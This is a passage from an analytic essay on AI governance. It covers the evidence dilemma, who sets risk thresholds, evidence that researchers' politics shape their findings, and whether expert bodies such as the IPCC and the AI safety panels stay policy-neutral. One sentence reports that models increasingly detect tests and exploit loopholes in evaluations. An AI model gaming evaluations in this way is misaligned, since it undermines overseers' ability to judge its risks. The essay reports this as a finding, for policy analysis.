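Real tests are less reliable than that, so they are less valuable. The size of the burden is also in dispute. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration requirement "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form, but independent assessments of every advanced model could take a lot of staff time. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) examines how much testing the EU can legally justify requiring under the AI Act, so that evaluations yield meaningful information without an excessive burden. Developers may also fear that the documents will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

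Casper and colleagues are closer to Bommasani's group than their tone suggests. Bommasani's group wants strong evidence before highly committal policies are adopted, and Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify delaying substantive ones. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which measures impose little burden.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

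An adviser can use the calculation to judge when waiting is reasonable. Suppose a test will settle the question in a year, and let *d* be the chance that, if the danger is real, the harm happens before the result arrives. For the cautious adviser, with *p* at 5% and *M* at 99*F*, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × *d* × 99*F*, or 4.95*dF*. The expected loss from restricting the model permanently now is 0.95*F*. Leaving aside the cost of the test, this adviser should wait only if *d* is below about 19%.

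Now suppose the government can lift the restriction after the test, and the loss from a needless year of it is only a tenth of *F*. The expected loss from acting now is then 0.095*F*, and the adviser should wait only if *d* is below about 2%. Premature rules are harmful largely because they are hard to remove, so a government that can credibly promise to repeal them needs less evidence to act. But it may be unable to make that promise, for the same reasons that sceptics worry about entrenchment.

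Waiting does not always produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes pre-release testing less reliable.

AI companies have sometimes acted on a low standard of proof. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though the tests had not shown that they would. Under the formula, this is justified when a safeguard's burden is small compared with the harm, but the same evidence wouldn't necessarily justify a ban.

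### Who should set the threshold?

Companies' own safety frameworks now contain many of these judgements. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as defining capability levels at which the company must strengthen security and limit how it releases the model.

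A capability threshold specifies what a model can do, not how much risk is acceptable. A company may promise to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, a phrase that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises as too imprecise to enforce consistently. Even from a precise threshold, the public could not learn how likely an attack was, how many people it might kill, or what chance of one the company would tolerate. The company has made a judgement about *F* and *M*, but readers cannot tell what it was. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) find that companies' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. They propose common minimum thresholds and derive those for cyberattacks and biological weapons from expected harm.

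Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they use different baselines. The choice matters. Suppose the yearly chance of a major biological attack is 1% without AI, and every developer will release a model only if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk from models already available. If ten models in a row each add 0.1 points, the chance doubles to 2% even though every developer stayed within its limit.

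Developers also have a private interest in where the threshold is set. Suppose that for society *M* is 99*F*, so the threshold is 1%. A developer that bears all of *F*, through lost sales, but only a tenth of *M* would set its threshold at about 9%. The bias could in principle go the other way, because a company may not count what customers lose when it holds back a useful product. In a race, though, much of what the company loses goes to its rivals, which makes *F* larger for the company than for society and pushes its threshold up.

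The law settles only part of the decision. EU legislators judged some uses of AI too harmful to allow, and the AI Act bans them as an "unacceptable risk". The legislators also chose the training threshold that triggers extra duties for the most capable models. In the US, President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 requires developers to specify their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explains. This lets voters see the thresholds but leaves the choice to the companies.

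Companies know the most about their models, which is a reason for them to help estimate *p*. That knowledge gives them no special authority over *F* and *M*, for much the same reason that Dahl thought nuclear strategists had no right to decide for everyone else. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk and leave companies and independent assessors to estimate whether a model exceeds it. It should set that level before the results come in, because a company that has already spent heavily on a model has an incentive to find the risk acceptable. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends specifying standards of evidence before testing where feasible, drawing on what affected communities know about the consequences. It also recommends that assessors justify the standard by how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it,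 whether it could be reversed, and what alternatives exist.

Even if a legislature made the decision, the question that a national AGI project raises would remain, because most of the people a model released in California could endanger cannot vote there.

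## Whether researchers' values affect their findings and the trust they receive

Douglas argues that a scientist's values can legitimately help decide how much evidence is enough but must not take the place of evidence. Outsiders can seldom tell from a single study which role values played, but they have a better chance across many studies. If left-wing economists keep finding that a tax does little harm and right-wing economists keep finding that it does a lot, values have probably influenced some of the findings.

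Researchers' values may influence their work harmlessly. Weber expected people who want to protect workers to study working conditions, and choosing a topic for that reason doesn't make the findings wrong. It is more serious if researchers who ask the same question each get the answer that suits their values. Readers can make up for a lopsided choice of topics by asking what nobody has studied, but they can't easily correct a distorted result because they don't know how large the distortion is.

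### Economists' politics and their estimates

In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) looked for both effects among members of the American Economic Association. Some economists leave a public record of their politics by giving money to candidates or signing petitions, such as those for or against a tax increase. Of 238 economists with both kinds of record, 164 leaned left on both, 73 leaned right on both, and none leaned left on one and right on the other. The researchers trained a computer program on the academic articles of 2,471 economists with known leanings to identify which phrases go with which politics. They then used it to estimate the leanings of economists who had left no record.

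The phrases mostly reflect what economists choose to study. "Food stamps" and "health insurance" were typical of the left, and "stock return" and "rent seeking" of the right. Economists in finance and macroeconomics leaned further right than average, and labour economists leaned well to the left.

Jelveh and colleagues looked for distortion by comparing economists who had estimated the same quantity, such as the number of jobs lost when the minimum wage rises or the effect of unions on productivity. They took 237 estimates, one per paper, from earlier reviews. Economists who wrote like right-wingers tended to report numbers that support less government intervention, and those who wrote like left-wingers tended to report the opposite. The pattern did not appear in 262 estimates with no clear bearing on party politics, such as the value of a recreational area. This makes it less likely that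 the method would find a political slant whatever the topic.

Taxes show how much this could matter. Let ε measure how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to tax. A standard formula for the best top rate is

1/(1 + 1.5ε)

If ε is 0.2, the rate is 1/1.3, or 77%. If ε is 0.44, it is 1/1.66, or 60%. Jelveh and colleagues calculate that moving from the most left-wing to the most right-wing researchers on this question would lower the recommended rate by about that much. The two figures come from a line fitted to all their data, not from two actual papers. Both also depend on a value judgement in the formula, which finds the rate that raises the most revenue from top earners. That rate is best only if the money they lose counts for nothing.

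The link between authors' politics and their estimates seems real, but the evidence for it is imprecise. Jelveh and colleagues tested the link in 324 versions of their analysis. It had the expected direction in 93% of them but was statistically significant in only 29%. When they randomly shuffled the authors' political leanings, fewer than 1% of the shuffles matched these results. For the 46 estimates whose authors had a public political record, the link had the same direction but was too weak to distinguish from zero.

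None of this shows that anyone deliberately distorted a result. Findings that change economists' politics, such as a discovery that high taxes do great damage turning someone into a Republican, don't seem to be the main explanation. Leanings estimated from the first half of a career still predicted the results, and few economists' leanings changed much after that. Researchers may also pick methods that they expect to work, and what they expect may depend on their politics, so they could act in good faith and still get a slanted answer.

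### Seventy-one teams with the same data

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) removed the choice of topic by giving 158 researchers in 71 teams the same data and the same question, whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the teams started, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the spread.

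One of the organisers has since changed his mind. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) argue that ideology affects findings through choices such as which statistical model a team uses, and that the first analysis missed this effect because it held those choices constant.

Once they stopped doing this and adjusted for things like the researchers' disciplines and experience, the 31 pro-immigration teams reported clearly more positive effects than the nine anti-immigration teams. The gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. Five choices together accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. They included whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by yearly arrivals, and whether to include survey data from 2016.

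Other participants also graded the teams' designs without seeing the results. Moderate teams had the highest average score (0.35), compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau note that graders may have preferred conventional designs, and that an unconventional design could be closer to the truth.

Borjas and Breznau's main finding is in dispute. Before the adjustments, the two groups' average estimates hardly differed, at 0.014 and −0.019. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) say the gap depends on a coding error in the adjustment. The model makes a separate correction for each mix of disciplines. Four teams were the only ones in their category, so the correction fully absorbed their results, and 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis had no influence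 on the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl included those estimates, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they tried 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

Breznau and Borjas (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that nothing in the critique warrants a correction. Another version of the reply calls the claim of a coding error "simply false". They add that Auspurg and Brüderl have checked more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which looks like a bias of its own. It may be, but people who check others' work may also pick studies that already look weak, which would be another case of selection.

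A result that depends on how the analyst classifies four teams is not firmly established, whether the coding was a mistake or a defensible choice. The 81 null results don't show that ideology has no effect either, because with only nine anti-immigration teams, a moderate bias could easily go unnoticed. The question was also an odd one for detecting bias, since two pro-immigration researchers could be hoping for opposite answers. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare.

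The evidence on how researchers judge each other's work is cleaner, because experimenters can assign the conclusions at random. Borjas and Breznau describe a classic study in which psychologists each reviewed one of two manuscripts, identical except that one reported student activists to be better adjusted than other students and the other reported them to be worse adjusted. Left-leaning reviewers gave higher marks to the version favorable to the activists. In a later experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the same research design more highly when its conclusion suited left-liberal views. If reviewers behave this way, a published literature can lean one way even when every author is careful.

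AI governance researchers could copy the many-teams design. They could give teams that favour one AGI project and teams that favour several the same records of safety tests and release dates, and ask both whether competition shortens testing. To avoid an argument like the one over the four teams, they should recruit enough people on each side and specify the analysis in advance.

### What taking sides costs

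Researchers with sound results may still lose their audience by campaigning. John Kotcher, who studies science communication at George Mason University, told Eos (*Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*) that scientific fields put "a lot of normative pressure" on their members to avoid anything resembling advocacy.

He and his colleagues tested whether this caution is necessary. They showed over 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as a co-author explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The post had six versions, ranging from plain information to endorsements of specific policies, according to Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting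 of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that in five of the six cases, neither Wilson nor his colleagues lost credibility.

The experiment took place in 2014, and the results appeared in 2017. A later study of a different kind of advocacy was much less reassuring. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) collected 4,260 responses, telling a random selection of participants about the endorsement and comparing them with participants whom Zhang had not told. Among Trump supporters, the news greatly reduced trust in *Nature* and made them less likely to take up its information about COVID-19.

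Trump supporters also trusted scientists in general less, though Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, describe this drop as considerably smaller. Zhang found only small gains in trust among Biden supporters, and these were mostly not statistically significant.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Kotcher's scientist was an individual talking about his own subject, whereas *Nature* is an institution that took a side in an election. The headline results also measure different things, and an average can hide a partisan split. Suppose a post raises trust in a scientist by ten points among readers from one party and lowers it by ten points among an equal number from the other. Average trust doesn't change, but that shouldn't much reassure an adviser who needs both parties to listen.

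On this evidence, an institution that endorses a candidate risks losing the most trust, while a scientist who calls for action within their own field often risks little. It is harder to say how much trust a scientist loses by making a controversial policy demand. *Controversy matters*, by Beall, Myers and colleagues, varied the topic (flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather) and whether the scientist offered only information, an uncontroversial solution or a controversial one, in order to separate the effects of the two. It also asked readers what they thought the scientist's motives were. A test for AI researchers would need a similar design, because a call for better security at AI companies may annoy far fewer people than a call to nationalise them.

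Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of Biden or Trump, which makes the loss of trust look hard to justify. But the trial ran in July and August 2021, according to its registration, *Political Endorsements and Trust in Science during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. This was long after the election, when most people had made up their minds about both men, so the trial is weak evidence about what an endorsement does during a campaign. Editors who think they have a duty to speak could also accept the loss of trust.

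If researchers' politics correlate with their estimates even as modestly as Jelveh and colleagues found, readers have some reason to discount results from those with a known political allegiance. They have less reason to ignore a journal's information about a pandemic because of its editors' views on a presidential candidate.

### Testing Friedman on economists

Friedman thought that disagreements about policy come mostly from different predictions. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) tested this in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* by surveying specialists in labour economics and in public economics (the study of taxes and government spending) at 40 leading American universities in 1996. Replies came from 65 labour economists (39% of those asked) and 69 public economists (66%).

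The survey asked respondents for their views on policies, their best estimates of the relevant quantities, and their values, such as whether equality matters more than efficiency. The table shows how strongly the answers were typically linked, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

| Link between | Labour economists | Public economists |
|---|---|---|
| Values and policy views | 0.53 | 0.35 |
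| Estimates and policy views | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Estimates and the policies they directly bear on | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Values and estimates | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Values predicted policy views much better than estimates did, even when economic theory says the estimate should matter.

The minimum wage, Friedman's own example, came out badly for Friedman. Fuchs and colleagues combined the values questions into a score from 0 (furthest right) to 100 (furthest left). Their fitted line for support for a higher minimum wage, also out of 100, was

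support = 1.06 × values score − 4.94

The average Democrat among the labour economists had a values score of 62, which predicts support of about 61. The average Republican scored 32, which predicts about 29. Values alone accounted for about half of the variation in support. The economists' forecasts of how many teenage jobs the increase would destroy accounted for 2.5%, and adding them to the values score barely improved the prediction.

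Factual estimates mattered more on another question, whether states rather than local districts should pay for schools. The economists' estimates of how this would affect test scores explained 24% of the variation in their views, and their values explained 11%.

Friedman's defenders have some good replies. In his account, the two sides disagree about whether a minimum wage reduces poverty, but the survey question was about teenage jobs. Two economists could expect the same job losses but different effects on poverty. The survey also measured forecasts with a single number and values with four questions, and the cruder measure of forecasts would make them look less important than they are. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that another survey, by Robert Whaples, did find less support for a higher minimum wage among labour economists who expected bigger job losses, although Whaples did not adjust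 for their values.

Experts may also be the wrong people for testing Friedman's claim. An earlier survey of 50 health economists by Fuchs found that they largely agreed about what determines health but disagreed about health policy. When people agree on most of the facts, their remaining disagreements are mostly about values. Citizens who have not seen the evidence might behave more as Friedman expected.

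Fuchs and colleagues also found that values and estimates were associated more often than chance would explain. At the usual 5% threshold, about one link in twenty should have looked significant by chance, but 30% did for labour economists and 18% for public economists. Economists may adjust their estimates to fit their values, or the reverse, and newer surveys leave the same ambiguity. Van Gunten (2023), in *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data*, finds that economists' views on an important set of policy questions align ideologically, even though economists agree fairly often. *The Moral Narratives of Economists* reports a relationship between economists' moral judgements and their empirical views, and concludes that moral narratives affect research conclusions, though a survey taken at one time can't establish that direction of influence.

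### Are disputes about AI factual?

The health economists agreed about most of the facts, whereas the AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey were split over whether there is at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Differing predictions could therefore easily explain more of the disagreement about AI than they did among the labour economists.

The break-even calculation for a single AGI project suggests how to find out. Researchers could each give their own figures for *a* (the cut in the chance of losing control), *b* (the rise in the chance of dictatorship) and how much worse losing control would be, and then compare the last figure with *b*/*a*. Here are three invented researchers:

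| Researcher | *a* | *b* | *b*/*a* | How many times worse is losing control? | Should prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | One project |
| Eli | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Several |
| Fay | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Several |

Eli and Fay both oppose Dana. Eli would change his mind if he accepted Dana's forecasts, but Fay already accepts them and thinks a lasting dictatorship would be four times as bad as losing control. If most critics of a single project were like Eli, Friedman would be right about this dispute. Some people might also campaign for one policy while their answers imply the other, perhaps because they object to concentrated power on principle or because they picked a side first.

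There is some evidence about how forecasts and values combine in the public debate. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each of three camps:

| Text | Forecast or diagnosis | Main values | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Misaligned superintelligence would disempower humanity or wipe it out | Survival | An international halt or strict limits |
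| The investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | More technology can solve any material problem | Growth, ambition, freedom to build | As little regulation as possible |
| The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms | Technology already harms marginalised communities | Justice, sharing of power | Communities can refuse harmful systems |

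Much of the disagreement between the first two camps seems to be the kind Friedman described. Andreessen presumably doesn't want humanity to die out, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doesn't object to abundance. If either accepted the other's forecast, their policy would probably change a good deal. The third camp is harder to persuade with forecasts. Someone who thinks the people affected by a technology should be able to reject it may not care much that it will make the world richer on average.

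This comparison is only suggestive. People write manifestos to recruit supporters, and one text can't represent a whole camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev also chose the camps for their differing assessments of AI's risks, so the selection partly explains the sharp differences in the camps' forecasts.

Even a purely factual dispute may last if people don't accept the same evidence. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that research on human subjects, such as experiments and interviews, is valuable for understanding AI's harms, but technical researchers tended to value it less than others did and worked with other disciplines less often. A technical researcher who doubts the value of interviews may not change their forecast in response to a good interview study. The team recruited mainly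 through one conference, and most respondents were academics in North America or Europe, so the survey may miss sharper divisions elsewhere.

Policymakers from different parties may not even see the same studies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Furnas and co-authors, who found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by US congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both the Democratic and Republican sides.

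Random selection could produce a similar overlap. If each side picked 5,000 papers at random from the same pool of 50,000, they would have about 500 in common out of 9,500 different papers, which is also about 5%. The small overlap may also partly reflect the parties' interest in different subjects. So the figure alone doesn't show that either side avoids unwelcome findings. It does mean that staff on one side will seldom have read what the other side relies on, so evidence that could have changed their forecasts may never reach them.

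## Expert reports that inform without recommending

Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to read the same papers on their own if the two parties in the US Congress rarely do. One remedy is to commission a single report from experts they all accept. Countries that want opposite policies will use such a report only if it doesn't take sides, so the writers usually promise not to recommend anything. The usual wording, that a report should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988.

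### Where the rule came from

Mahony explains in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that one of the IPCC's working groups debated policy alternatives during the first assessment, from 1988 to 1990. Most of the participants came from rich countries, and several developing countries did not want such a body to work out the world's climate policy. In 1990 governments set up a separate committee to draft the UN climate convention, and the IPCC increasingly presented itself as a scientific body.

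The IPCC's governing principles, which date from 1998, require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", though the reports may cover facts that bear on particular policies (IPCC, 2013). So an IPCC report may estimate how far a carbon tax would cut emissions and what it would cost, but it may not tell governments to introduce one.

### How the IPCC applies it

Governments and participating organisations nominate experts for IPCC reports. The elected officers of each working group choose authors from these lists, or add others whose publications they know (IPCC, 2011). Governments agree the outline before the writing starts. Experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second.

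Authors and governments divide control of the final text. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2018), lead authors are responsible for the chapters. Governments first approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with authors present to check that it still matches the chapters. They then accept the chapters as a whole, without debating each line. The IPCC (2024) says that this endorsement underpins a report's authority. A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary will find it awkward to dismiss later.

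Governments also use the session to bargain over wording. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's sixth assessment synthesis report. Relying on the one news outlet allowed in the room, the article says that the US, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters and fossil fuel producers succeeded in weakening the message. After governments approve a summary, authors may have to change their chapters to match it, though they must list those changes in writing.

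Under the principles, differing views on science go into the report, and differing views on policy go into the record of the meeting. The IPCC (2024) also tells review editors, who oversee the handling of comments, to make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain.

Informing without recommending works only if people agree on whether they are disagreeing about facts or values. The climate convention commits countries to avoiding "dangerous" interference with the climate, and "dangerous", like "safe", both describes and evaluates. In the IPCC's 2001 report, one group of authors drew the "burning embers" diagram, which used blurred colours to show how various impacts grow more serious as temperatures rise. They wanted policymakers to decide for themselves what counted as dangerous. According to Mahony, a US government reviewer thought that even implying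 there was enough evidence to make that judgement came too close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought the diagram made warming look too safe. When authors revised the chapter for the next report, a US reviewer found it almost "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to say more about the proposed limit of 2°C.

Mahony concludes that nobody can permanently settle the boundary between science and policy. The dispute shows that countries disagree about what a neutral report may include, but they may still be able to tell a forecast of what 2°C of warming would do from a judgement that this would be dangerous.

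### Two expert bodies on AI

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its second edition came out on 3 February 2026. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027. Both groups of experts promise to inform policy without recommending any, but they organise their work differently from the IPCC.

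| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Authors chosen by elected officers, mostly from lists that governments and organisations supply | Over 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations | 40 members from every region, serving in a personal capacity |
| Who controls the text | Authors control the chapters, and governments approve the summary | The chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writing team | The members |
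| Where disagreement appears | In the chapters or an annex | In the text, where the writers include it | In the text, with a general disclaimer |

The Secretary-General promised an open call for nominations to the UN panel, so candidates did not need a government to put them forward.

No government can strike a sentence from either AI report, which protects the writers from the kind of bargaining that EcoWatch describes. The writers can also work faster. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a review of evidence up to December 2025. But because no government has agreed to the findings, a minister who dislikes one can call it the experts' opinion.

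The *International AI Safety Report* has a writing group that includes people who have publicly disagreed with each other. Sayash Kapoor thinks it is meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from AGI, while Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar have put a rough upper limit on part of that probability. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper differ over how much evidence should come before regulation. A sentence that all of them accept deserves some trust. But according to the disclaimer, the report may not represent any individual contributor's views, so readers can't tell which sentences Kapoor, for example, would reject.

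The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a similar problem. It describes its report as a "broad consensus" and expects no member to endorse every point, so readers don't know whether all 40 members support a given sentence or only 25 do.

A claim that appears in both reports should not count as two independent findings. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel also cites that report for several of its claims.

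### Three findings and the risk they assume

Bengio and colleagues say that current techniques can make AI systems fail less often, "but not to the level required in many high-stakes settings". Researchers can measure how often a system fails, but somebody has to decide what level to require. Suppose an AI tool recommends the wrong dose for 1% of patients and doctors do so for 2%. A hospital that only wants to improve on its doctors would use the tool. Another hospital might demand a rate of 0.01%, because one faulty tool could repeat the same mistake in a thousand hospitals. The finding would be purely empirical if the writers gave the failure rate and said whose requirement it missed, such as a medical regulator's.

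The UN panel's most prominent finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. The evidence about measurement is good. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, while other tests became too easy to distinguish strong models. The claim about governance is harder to check because no common scale measures both capabilities and governance. Even if governance were shown to lag, a government would still have to judge whether the risk was too high.

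Here is an invented example. A model's potential for harm doubles each year, and its safeguards let through a shrinking share of that harm.

| Year | Potential harm | Share that gets through | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 8% | 16 |
| 3 | 400 | 6% | 24 |

The safeguards improve every year but still fall behind. Someone who would accept harm of up to 20 should want stricter rules by the third year. Someone whose limit is 5 should have wanted them from the start, and someone whose limit is 50 can wait. All three can accept the finding that safeguards lag behind capabilities. Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, went further in the UN's press release and called the risks "too high", which is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

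The third finding concerns chatbots that flatter and agree with vulnerable users. The panel reports that researchers found harmful responses in 9% of interactions and that plaintiffs blame chatbots for several deaths. It then says "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. Here the panel is assuming that society should not accept the present level of harm and that companies will not reduce it enough voluntarily. The panel could have kept to its rule by writing, "If governments want fewer harmful responses than companies produce now, voluntary measures are unlikely to be enough", and giving its evidence for that forecast.

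In the same paragraph, the panel considers banning children from using generative AI. It objects that a ban would get in the way of useful educational and medical tools and would do nothing for adults. Both points are probably true, but the panel doesn't estimate how many children a ban would protect, so readers see only its drawbacks.

Elsewhere the panel calls AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, a change that "demands action". It also describes a UN-based platform for dialogue as a promising option, which is awkward because the UN created the panel. By these tests the *International AI Safety Report* follows the rule more closely, because its value judgement about failure rates depends on the single word "required", whereas the UN panel sometimes makes outright recommendations.

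### The Secretary-General's message

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, presented the preliminary report in New York. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he drew the lesson that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have, and then told governments, "Do not wait."

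The first statement is a forecast. The advice also requires the premise that keeping this say is worth the risk of adopting bad rules. A minister who expects early rules to entrench today's leading companies could accept the forecast and reject the advice. Guterres was entitled to add the premise because he is a political leader and he called the message his own. He also said he respected the panel's independence, and he left the co-chairs to present the findings. The scientists supplied the findings and a politician said openly what he wanted to do about them, which is how the rule should work.

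In the press release, however, Guterres attributed part of the advice to the scientists, saying that the report's message was clear and included a warning that "the cost of waiting is rising". The panel's executive summary makes that reading easier, because it describes the evidence dilemma only as the danger that evidence will come too late and omits the danger of acting too early.

Outsiders have described the panel's work in different ways. UN News (2026) calls its role "scientific rather than regulatory", and a commentary from Fudan University says its task is to record where scientists agree and disagree. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* says the report sets out "the policy choices needed" for AI to serve humanity.

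### What a neutral report can still do to policy

A report can steer policy through its choice of subjects, even if every sentence in it is neutral. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has eight sections on particular risks, including one on losing control of AI but none on concentration of power. In the break-even calculation for a single AGI project, a minister who relied on this report would learn a good deal about *a*, the possible cut in the risk of losing control, and little about *b*, the possible rise in the risk of dictatorship. The UN panel does discuss concentration, and warns that it could enable "authoritarian capture". The new edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly because the UN panel would cover wider concerns. But a minister who reads only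 one of the reports gets a lopsided picture.

Neutral reports can also leave decision-makers without the comparisons they need. Bengio and colleagues describe many ways to assess the risks of AI and list them alphabetically, from audits to system safety analysis, which avoids favouring any method. But a minister who can fund audits or red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system and find its weaknesses), but not both, will not learn which would prevent more harm. The omission is understandable, because there is little evidence about how well any of these practices work.

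Seeking consensus can also make writers too cautious. Mahony describes how an IPCC report left out extreme but highly uncertain projections of sea-level rise. Critics replied that people planning coastal cities would want to know about a possible rise of seven metres even if it was unlikely. This problem could be worse for AI, because the most serious possible harms often have the least evidence.

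### Mapping whole policies

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch propose another approach in *Cartography of pathways* (2015). They want experts to act as mapmakers, who describe several complete policies, each with its aims, means and practical consequences, and leave politicians to choose among them. Experts would need to agree only that each description was sound, not on which policy was best.

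Robbins and Li leave the choice of aims to people outside economics, and ask economists to work out what follows from those aims. Edenhofer and Kowarsch, who draw on the philosopher John Dewey, think people often revise their aims when they learn what pursuing them involves. In their example, a government wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and uses carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. These policies greatly expand bioenergy (fuel from crops and other plants). Clearing land for the crops releases greenhouse gases, and food prices may rise. The government now has to consider food security, which was not among its original aims, and it might even relax the 2°C limit.

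They believe facts and values are so entangled that no research is free of values. But their example does not require giving up Hume's distinction between the two. The food price forecast changes the government's plan only because the government already cared whether people could afford to eat.

They suggest working in stages:

1. Researchers and the people affected agree on what the problem is, or set out the rival ways of describing it.
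2. They explore several paths, including side effects, and state the uncertainties and value judgements in each.
3. The public debates the paths and politicians choose one.
4. Researchers check what the chosen policy actually did, and the next assessment starts from there.

The IPCC has done some of this. Its 2014 report on cutting emissions explored several levels of ambition without recommending one.

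For AI, a very simplified map might look like this:

| | Several licensed companies | One US-led project | International halt above a set capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Keep power dispersed | Make it possible to pause without a close Western rival | Gain time to make advanced AI safe |
| Means | Licences, audits, help with security | A merger law, public money, outside oversight | A treaty, tracking of AI chips, inspections |
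| Consequences to estimate | Cuts to safety tests; thefts of model weights | China's response; the project leaders' power | Secret training; delays to new medicines |
| Value assumption | Dispersed power is worth some extra risk of an accident | A lower risk of an accident is worth some concentration of power | Lower risk is worth waiting longer for the benefits |
| Reason to reconsider | Companies test less whenever rivals release a model | Leaders evade their overseers | Inspectors can't detect large training runs |

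A full map would need a numerical estimate, with a range, for each consequence under each policy and each speed of technical progress. Bengio and colleagues already present four scenarios for AI up to 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration, but these don't cover what governments might do in response. Estimating six consequences of three policies under all four scenarios would require 72 estimates.

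Part of the benefit would come from what the columns have in common. If better protection for model weights helped on all three paths, governments could fund it before settling the larger dispute. Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect a map to reveal such overlaps even between people whose basic values conflict.

The UN panel has already compared a small set of options, four degrees of openness ranging from fully proprietary models to models that outsiders help to build. Greater openness gives outsiders more control but leaves the developer with almost no way to prevent misuse. The panel follows its rule by not saying which degree is best. The one exception to the rule is an entry that calls proprietary developers' present ability to prevent misuse "insufficient".

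### The case for the stricter rule

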